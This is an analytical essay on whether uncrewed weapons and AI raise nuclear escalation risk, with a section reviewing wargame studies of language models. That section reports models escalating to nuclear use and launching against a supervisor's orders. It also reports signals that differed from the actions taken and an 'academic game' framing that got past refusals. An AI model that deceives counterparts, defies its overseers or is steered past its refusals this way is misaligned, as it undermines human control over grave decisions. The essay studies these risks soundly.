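On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Relations were already tense because President Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Trump prepared to strike Iran but called off the attack, and wrote the next day that it would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He told reporters, "We had nobody in the drone," and said a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

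Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* argues that Iran's shootdown of a US Global Hawk didn't start a wider war because the drone had no crew. Trump's explanation supports this, and the Global Hawk was expensive, which suggests that restraint isn't limited to cheap drones. But Trump still came close to attacking Iran. He also said he changed his mind after hearing how many Iranians might die, which could have swayed him after the loss of a crewed plane too.

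An Iranian commander said afterwards that a crewed American aircraft had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If that is true, the drone made the incident less deadly, but it may also have given Iran a target it dared to hit.

### Cheaper action could mean more incidents

Governments may take more risks with vehicles they are willing to lose. In a paper on autonomous weapons, the machine-learning researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes an offensive war less politically damaging for the government that starts it, because fewer of its soldiers are killed or injured. They expect this to cause more small conflicts between well-matched rivals, any of which could grow into a larger war. This is a forecast, but it agrees with research that Lin-Greenberg cites, in which American presidents, security officials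 and the public were more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft.

The other side may also become more willing to shoot. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that leaders who expect little retaliation are more likely to attack a rival's drones. Uncrewed forces could therefore lead to more incidents, though each might be less dangerous.

Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war and losing a drone has a 5 per cent chance. If a government lost four drones instead of one crewed aircraft, and the 5 per cent risks were independent, the chance of war would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. With five losses it would be about 22.6 per cent, which is higher than the risk from losing the crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects a state's patience to run out if repeated attacks damage its ability to operate, so later losses might also be more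 dangerous than the first.

More flights can also help. Other scholars argue that drones deter aggression by spotting military preparations early, which makes each side less likely to misjudge the other. This benefit depends on what the drones are sent to find. SIPRI (2025) warns that autonomous systems able to attack nuclear forces may threaten a rival's second-strike capability. The owner of such a system might worry less about losing it than the rival would about finding it.

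### Does an empty vehicle show less resolve?

Soldiers stationed in an allied country make it harder for their government to stand aside if the ally is attacked, because the attack would probably kill some of them. A force of drones leaves the government freer to back out. This helps it avoid an unwanted war, but makes its promise to defend the ally less convincing, because if it won't go to war over a lost Predator drone, its rival can work that out too.

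The political scientist Amy Zegart has argued that cheap weapons such as drones can make a threat more believable because a government can afford to keep using them. Her argument fits a long campaign against a weaker opponent better than a nuclear crisis, which tests whether a government will accept a terrible loss. Drones may therefore be better for watching a disputed border than for showing an ally that help will come.

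### RAND's wargame

Both problems appeared in a wargame that the American research organisation RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All the countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves.

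China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders, but the carrier was old-fashioned enough to operate without it. Japan and the United States then held a large naval exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China watched the exercise but took no other action.

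Next, a Chinese AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare against shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. They responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, killing more people, and declared victory when the fleets withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

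Yuna Huh Wong, who led the project, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that people react more strongly to losing a crew. But Japan and the United States sank the submarine in response to attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft, and those attacks may have seemed safe.

The two sides also used machines differently. China let AI make many of its decisions but still had crews on many of its ships and submarines, because it had been slow to modernise them. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into danger. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considers the American and Japanese arrangement less likely to cause escalation, because people have a chance to notice a mistake before acting on it and the loss of a machine creates less demand for revenge.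 China's arrangement combined fast decisions by machines with human losses.

But the more cautious arrangement also left Japan and the United States reacting to Chinese moves for much of the game. A government that saw this result might hand more decisions to machines, even if it accepted that doing so was dangerous.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves better supports two other causes, the Americans' confusion about the one-ship blockade and China's readiness to attack uncrewed targets. The side that relied more on people decided to sink the submarine.

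RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the human signals used in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. This is a prediction about future systems, and none of the reported moves shows a machine missing an offer to stop. The clearest misunderstanding was by people, who couldn't interpret a machine's decision. RAND's concern is still reasonable. If a captain turned away to show restraint, a program might register only that the ship had changed course, and an AI trained to win battles might treat the gap as a chance to attack.

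Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy the machines had. China's lack of reaction to the naval exercise suggests that such a signal can go unnoticed or fail to impress. RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker commitment.

A single game can reveal a path to war that its designers hadn't thought of, but not how likely that path is or whether the same players would have escalated without AI. In RAND's game, opponents could surprise each other, but there was no matching game without autonomous weapons to compare it with. Lin-Greenberg's games included that comparison but no live opponent. Neither dealt with vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

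### Forces that can turn back

A leader can call back a nuclear-armed bomber after it takes off, but nobody can call back a missile once it has left its silo. The bomber can fly for hours and return with its weapons. If American bombers had taken off during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, they would have been safer from an attack on their bases, and the president would still have had time to decide.

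During the Cold War, American procedure required bomber crews sent off on warning to fly to a fixed point well outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received a valid coded order to continue. A crew whose radio failed would therefore return home.

Recall can help end a crisis because the other side may be able to see it. A government can disperse its bombers or put them in the air to show it is serious, then bring them home as part of a settlement. It needn't give up any weapons, and it can send the bombers up again if the settlement fails. But the signal doesn't always get through. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces and had armed B-52 bombers fly over the Arctic, hoping to make the Soviet Union press North Vietnam to end the war. Soviet policy did not obviously change. Bombers taking off can also look like preparation for a first strike,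 which is dangerous if the opponent is already considering preemption.

Much of this advantage comes from speed, visibility and a working radio link, none of which requires a crew. An uncrewed bomber could follow the same rule and turn back unless it received a coded order. But a crew can question a strange order or report that something is wrong with the aircraft, and is harder to deceive by hacking the aircraft's computers. General Rand's preference for a crew on the B-21 reflects this kind of concern. The Air Force has said the aircraft is designed to fly with or without a crew, so his preference was a choice about how to use it rather than a technical necessity.

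Nuclear patrols are dangerous even with crews aboard. B-52s carrying nuclear bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive material. After the second, the United States stopped routinely keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

Crews can also panic. On 27 October 1962, the day of the shootdown over Cuba, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. It had lost contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, said the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, before other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Historians dispute parts of this story, but if Orlov was right, the danger arose from the captain's reaction and passed because other officers were there to calm him.

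### What Poseidon would do without orders

Russia's Poseidon would operate in similar isolation with nobody aboard. In October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its nuclear power unit for the first time. A few days later Russia launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry Poseidon. These announcements suggest progress toward deployment, but Schwartz and Horowitz still considered Poseidon under development ten months later.

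In principle, such a vehicle could calm a crisis by making retaliation more certain, since it would be hard to find and could stay at sea far longer than any crew could. Poseidon would also be a poor weapon for a disarming strike, because it would need almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour and couldn't reach missile silos far inland. But Russia already has submarines that carry nuclear missiles, so the gain in survivability may be small.

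Leaders might change their minds during the vehicle's three-day journey, but reaching it would be difficult because seawater blocks most radio waves. Very-low-frequency signals reach only a few tens of metres down. Extremely-low-frequency signals go deeper, but they carry so little information that they are useful only for short coded messages. The vehicle could rise towards the surface or trail an antenna to listen for orders, but this would increase the risk of detection.

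Its designers would therefore have to decide what it should do if it lost contact. If it attacked, jamming or a broken antenna could start a nuclear war. If it waited or went home, an enemy could neutralise it by destroying the command links, so it would add little protection against decapitation. The rule that makes a bomber safe is hard to reconcile with a weapon meant to retaliate after its government can no longer send orders. Russia's choice of rule isn't publicly known.

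A rival would also find it harder to see an uncrewed vehicle being recalled than a bomber. If Russia promised to withdraw a vehicle from the American coast, the United States might be unable to confirm that it had left, or that it had ever been there. Even a real withdrawal would then do little to reassure the United States.

Capture is another danger. In December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later. The dispute stayed small, but the drone was unarmed and collected ocean data. If a navy seized a nuclear-armed vehicle, its government might see the seizure as a drone incident, while the vehicle's owner might see it as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

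Discussions in Lin-Greenberg's wargames give some reason to expect a harsher reaction. Three of the four drone teams thought Katunia could learn something sensitive from the wreckage, but they generally didn't think a Predator was valuable enough to risk going in after it. One officer said the United States could send special forces or carry out a strike if it lost an "extremely sensitive aircraft". Few things would be more sensitive than a lost nuclear weapon, so we can't assume that people would show the same restraint over Poseidon as they do over ordinary drones.

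An accident could cause a similar problem. If an uncrewed vehicle had a reactor failure or collision at sea, it would have no crew in danger, but nobody would be aboard to contain the damage or report what had happened. If this happened near a foreign coast during a crisis, the owner would have to explain why the vehicle was there while trying to persuade the other side that it wasn't attacking.

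### Remote control and autonomy

People on the ground controlled both the Global Hawk that Iran shot down and the type of drone in Lin-Greenberg's scenario. The evidence of restraint therefore concerns uncrewed vehicles under human control. It may also apply to the loss of an autonomous vehicle, since that wouldn't kill a crew either. It is much less useful for predicting how a government would respond to an autonomous vehicle's actions. If the vehicle killed people, their government would be under pressure to retaliate whether or not a human had chosen the target.

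The victim's government would also have to work out whether the attack was ordered, chosen by software or caused by a malfunction. That uncertainty could help both sides if the owner blamed a fault, offered compensation and grounded similar vehicles. But a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to give the same explanation, so a frightened opponent might not believe it.

An operator can recall a remotely controlled drone only while the communications link works. If an enemy jams the link, the drone needs a preset instruction, and the safest is usually to return home. Autonomy would allow it to continue the mission instead. Commanders who expect jamming have a good military reason to want that, but if their government agreed to a ceasefire while the link was down, it could not recall the drone.

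## Do language models escalate when they play out nuclear crises?

A language model could influence a nuclear crisis without controlling any weapons. Officials could ask it to summarise intelligence, draft options for a leader or predict an adversary's next move. Shanahan warns that even models used early in planning, to define a problem and analyse a mission, can amplify other inputs that shape nuclear decisions. By May 2024 Palantir, Scale AI and other companies were building decision tools based on language models for the US military, according to *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

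Researchers have tested language models by having them play national leaders or advisers in invented crises. The results may not show what would happen in a real crisis, because a model that fires nuclear weapons in a game might not advise an official to fire them, and the official might ignore the advice if it did.

### Two studies from 2024

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic and Llama-2 Chat from Meta. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries. Each turn, every country chose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear launches. Another language model then described the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully and others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

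All five models escalated unpredictably in some form, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one trained without human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), however, describes violent and nuclear moves as outliers among mostly peaceful actions. It adds that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 later models, including launching nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders.

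Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play out a crisis in the Taiwan Strait between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats. The teams advised the US president over two moves, choosing from 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams of people with similar backgrounds.

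GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. In the first move, both models favoured rules that let the ships return fire. They also chose more often than the experts to let a new AI weapon pick targets or fire by itself. In the second move, the models were not clearly more or less aggressive than the experts.

Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100 when the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing. Those priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

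### The rules of Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. One power, State Alpha, had 1,944 nuclear warheads but a small army. The other, State Beta, had 347 and a much larger army.

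Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then declared an intended action, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an actual action, which could differ from it. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, adapted from an escalation ladder that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw a description of each option but not its numerical value.

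| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic restraint |
| 0 | Return to the starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear steps, from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats, including a test explosion |
| 450 | One tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Nuclear attack on a homeland base; several tactical strikes |
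| 850 and 950 | Threat to destroy cities; final warning before doing so |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities had less effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Any choice at 125 or above carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the ladder. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

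These rules rewarded escalation because a player that kept choosing milder actions than its opponent would lose territory. However, nuclear combat destroyed much of both sides' forces, and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose full-scale nuclear war at once. The models received the results of earlier turns, so they had the information to infer how the rules rewarded escalation.

### How often did the models use nuclear weapons?

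Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. But he counts every move at 450 or above, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats rather than attacks. He also mentions three cases in which a side threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those cases came from three different games in which nobody went on to use one, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

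King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to signalling and threats. The paper gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which may explain the difference.

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
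| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Nuclear use also looks more routine when measured by share of games than by share of moves. In an appendix, Payne counts 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 moves, or 11 per cent.

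Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose full-scale war, but the main text repeatedly attributes both cases to the accident rule.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of moves. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn escalation than surrender, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring could also be part of the explanation, since conceding gave ground to any opponent that didn't concede as much.

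### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve stopped after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2's median peak on the ladder rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and the share of its games that reached 450 rose from 17 to 100 per cent. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, all of which would go to the side with more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. In its written reasoning, it described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

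A nuclear strike on the final turn of a game carries less risk than in a real crisis, because the game ends before the opponent can retaliate. Real crises have deadlines too, such as an ultimatum that expires at midnight, but the opponent can still retaliate afterwards. The results therefore show that a fixed end can make a model more aggressive, but an ordinary ultimatum would probably have a smaller effect.

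The deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. In one, both sides were told that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, the enemy was trying to overthrow the government and all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of each scenario. He writes that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when told that survival required striking first. That would suggest the deadline caused the escalation, but his list of games without deadlines doesn't include that scenario.

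### Did the models do what they signalled?

Claude's actions were within 50 points of its signals 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude was most reliable when the stakes were low. Below 200 on the ladder, its signals and actions matched 84 per cent of the time, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The numbers are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if Claude's signals were simply too mild whenever a crisis got worse.

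GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had signalled, so opponents came to expect restraint, sometimes wrongly. In one deadline game, it signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini forecast another conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 launched several nuclear strikes. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2 had signalled the same level of attack that it chose on that turn (725), so its signal was accurate until an accident turned the strikes into full-scale war.

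It isn't clear that the signals could have worked as warnings. According to one passage of the paper, opponents had to decide whether to trust a signal before seeing the accompanying action. According to another, neither side saw the other's signal until the following turn, so the warning would have arrived together with the attack.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 27 per cent of the time. To judge whether the threats helped, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. Believable threats didn't reliably calm a crisis either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by turn 4.

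### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

In the War on the Rocks article *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that models escalate because their training text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the games rather than the models. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, the crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way to end the crisis. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own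 terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and didn't name the models. Their players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they can't tell whether the goals, the free choice of moves or the models explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose running one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only its goals and how it chooses moves.

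Payne's own games are evidence that the rules don't explain all of the escalation. In his scenario about a test of alliance leadership, a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario, with the same scoring, for all 40 turns without going above 125. Each result comes from a single game.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Payne's tournament with the models released since. The closest test of the dispute is *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* by Touchent (2026), which includes later Claude and Gemini models. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a game. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent didn't, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians or ethics.

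Touchent varied how well Alpha was doing and ran each version 30 times. The table gives launch rates for five of the models with English prompts.

| Model | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

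When Alpha was already winning, the launch rate on the same prompt ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the model. The situation also mattered. Claude Opus launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha was losing and in none when the sides were level. GPT-5.2 launched every time, though it almost never used nuclear weapons in Payne's games without deadlines. A model's restraint in one game is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, especially one with a final round and no possibility of retaliation.

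Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Alpha was winning, adding an instruction to reason in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more in a simulated dispute over Greenland when the scenario emphasised coercion.

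These experiments suggest that a game's goals and rules can reward escalation, but that models differ widely in how readily they escalate in response. Panda and Reddie's explanation could account for part of this. Nobody has tested it by changing the training text and rerunning the same game.

### From playing a leader to advising one

In Touchent's experiment, the game setting also affected whether models would answer at all. Several, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them took part once he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. An official whose direct question was refused might therefore get a recommendation to launch by calling it a planning exercise.

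*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying the advice models give. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and at Scale AI. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models recommended what a named country should do. The options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

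Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The models included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than those in Payne's tournament. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's much higher headline figure, which counts whole games rather than single answers.

An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If a model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent of its answers, and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 31 answers would be 47 per cent. At 9 per cent, the chance would be 95 per cent. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues make this calculation, and answers in a real crisis wouldn't be independent, because each would depend on what had already happened. But the calculation shows that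 a low rate per answer doesn't guarantee restraint over a long crisis.

The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

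The models' recommendations depended more on the country than on the wording of the scenario. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that the gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a possible nuclear strike increased a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points.

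The study also offers some evidence on whether giving models a menu of options causes escalation. In a smaller test, the researchers let models reject all the options and propose something else, which the models did in 12 of 64 answers to crisis questions. Across all the topics in the study, the models proposed 40 alternatives. Most resembled one of the listed options, often with conditions attached, and only one had a nuclear element. This suggests that the menu didn't seriously distort the answers, though a single question can't show how free choice would affect a long game.

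We still don't know whether models give more aggressive advice than people would, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, did compare models with experts, but it used much older models and a crisis with no nuclear options. Its results were also more mixed than Payne suggests in citing it as evidence that models were significantly more aggressive.

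### What would a leader do with the advice?

Suppose a leader acting alone would choose nuclear escalation with probability b, and a model would recommend it with probability m. If the leader follows the model with probability a and otherwise decides alone, the chance of nuclear escalation becomes (1 − a)b + am, a change of a(m − b). If the leader follows the model 30 per cent of the time and the model recommends escalation 15 per cent of the time, the advice would raise a 5 per cent chance of escalation to 8 per cent but lower a 25 per cent chance to 22 per cent.

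The same model could therefore make one leader more likely to escalate and another less likely. Researchers have estimated m for invented scenarios, but none of these studies measures b or a for a leader in a nuclear crisis. The experiments on automation bias concerned aircraft identification, so they are weak evidence about a decision to go to war. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of advice on human decisions to future research. An experiment could test this effect by giving a model's recommendations to only some of the officials in a wargame. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach similarly wants to use wargames to identify where AI's influence on human choices could be dangerous.

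The formula also assumes that leaders accept advice at random, but they might mostly accept advice they already agree with. Unstable answers would make this easier, because an adviser who wanted a nuclear threat could ask the same question several times and pass on only the answers that supported one. A government could guard against this by requiring staff to report every run, or at least how often the answers disagreed.

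A forecast could affect a leader more than a recommendation. In the earlier example of preemption, a government that expected little retaliation would strike first once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 30 per cent. A model that raised the government's estimate from 20 to 35 per cent could therefore lead it to strike without recommending that it do so. In Payne's tournament, Gemini overestimated its opponents' next moves by an average of 55 points on the ladder, while GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43. Underestimation could also be dangerous if it led a government to provoke an opponent who was close to using nuclear weapons. The opponents in the tournament were other language models, so we can't assume the same errors would appear in forecasts about people.

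*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that models will matter most by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining. If that is right, counting the launches that models recommend would miss much of their influence, such as the options they leave out and the motives they attribute to an enemy.

### Exploring possibilities and predicting people

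Supporters of AI in planning see uses for models even if the models make poor decisions. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* calls for the American military to use language models to explore how a conflict might escalate and how adversaries might react, but to leave launch decisions to people. League and Dawson point out that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, while human players take months to play dozens. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, which is difficult with human players because they vary in background and mood.

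Like RAND's wargame, these games are better for finding possible paths to war than for estimating how likely those paths are. How often a path appears may reflect the model or the rules, even over hundreds of games. Running the same model more times makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. League and Dawson therefore want researchers to compare several models with one another, with human players and with mathematically optimal play.

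It is harder for a language model to stand in for a particular adversary. In *Human vs. Machine*, describing players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated decisions. Payne gave State Alpha a cautious leader and State Beta an unpredictable one with a high tolerance for risk, but he found that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. He presents this as evidence that the Cold War flavour of the profiles didn't dictate the results. But it is a serious weakness for a planner who wants to know how a particular leader would react, because the answer may depend more on the choice of model than on the description of the leader.

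Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a nuclear crisis might similarly reproduce the Cuban missile crisis, including its peaceful ending, even if the governments, weapons and stakes were quite different.

Panda and Reddie would use AI mainly to help people run wargames, by writing scenarios, working out the results of moves and recording what happened. They think games played only by models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson agree, but think the models are worth studying in their own right because people and AI may make future decisions together.

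## Does AI make a disarming first strike more tempting?

A leader who expects an attack would not benefit from striking first if most of the enemy's missiles would survive and could be fired back. AI might change this by helping an attacker carry out a disarming strike, a counterforce strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate effectively.

### The preemption threshold

The earlier formula for preemption becomes simpler if a crisis that passes peacefully counts as zero loss. Let a be the loss from striking first, mostly from the retaliation that follows, b the loss from suffering the enemy's first strike, and p the chance that the enemy attacks. The expected loss from waiting is then pb, so striking first is better when p exceeds a/b.

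If b is 100 and better tracking of the enemy's missiles cuts a from 80 to 40, the threshold falls from 80 to 40 per cent, even though the enemy has done nothing more threatening.

The same fall in *a* matters far less in calm times. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 wouldn't strike until *a* fell below 0.1, which would require an almost perfect disarming strike. Technology could therefore make a crisis much more dangerous without coming close to making a surprise attack attractive in peacetime.

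The formula leaves out other choices, such as putting forces on alert or launching on warning. It also assumes that a leader can assign a number to killing millions of people based on a guess about the enemy's intentions. For a leader who finds that unthinkable, *a* is very high, however well the tracking works.

### When each side fears the other's fear

So far p has been a fixed number, but each government's p depends partly on what it thinks the other is afraid of. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

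A small calculation shows how this fear can grow. Two governments each start by estimating a 10 per cent chance that the other has already decided to attack for reasons unrelated to fear. Neither knows how likely an attack must seem before the other would strike first, but each thinks this threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 95 per cent. Since 10 per cent is too low to make either strike, both estimates stay there.

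Suppose new tracking technology lowers the range to between 5 and 55 per cent. A tenth of the range is now below 10 per cent, so each government must allow for a 1-in-10 chance that the other is frightened enough to attack. This raises its estimate of the chance of being attacked from 10 to 19 per cent. But 28 per cent of the range is below 19 per cent, so the estimate rises again to 35 per cent, then to 64 per cent, and then to 100 per cent.

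Real governments don't follow such a chain of reasoning to its end. They can talk to each other, look for signs of restraint, or doubt that the other side is as calculating as in the model. The figures are invented, but they show how a fall in both thresholds can turn a modest fear into a large one without either government wanting war. Assured retaliation stops the process by keeping a, and therefore the thresholds, high.

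### Lieber and Press's argument

The best-known argument that technology is making disarming strikes easier is in *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017). Lieber and Press argued that nuclear deterrence had long depended on the impossibility of destroying a whole arsenal in a first strike, and that this impossibility was no longer safe to assume.

Governments protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having a lot of them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, International Security's short version of their article, Lieber and Press explain how each method has weakened. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. They put the chance at about 90 per cent by 2017, because submarines could fix their own positions more precisely and missiles had better guidance. Sensors had become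 better at finding hidden forces, and arsenals had shrunk since the Cold War, so an attacker had fewer targets to destroy.

They write that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 hardened silos. If an attacker fired two warheads at each silo and their failures were independent, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 figure and about two at the 2017 figure. Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller nuclear weapons, or sometimes conventional ones, which would kill fewer civilians. That could lower a by making the attack less appalling to the leader who orders it.

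AI has little to do with the improvement against silos, because silos don't move and attackers already know where they are. The calculation also applies only if the defender waits or doesn't see the attack coming, since otherwise it can launch its missiles before the silos are hit. AI matters more to the argument about weapons that governments hide.

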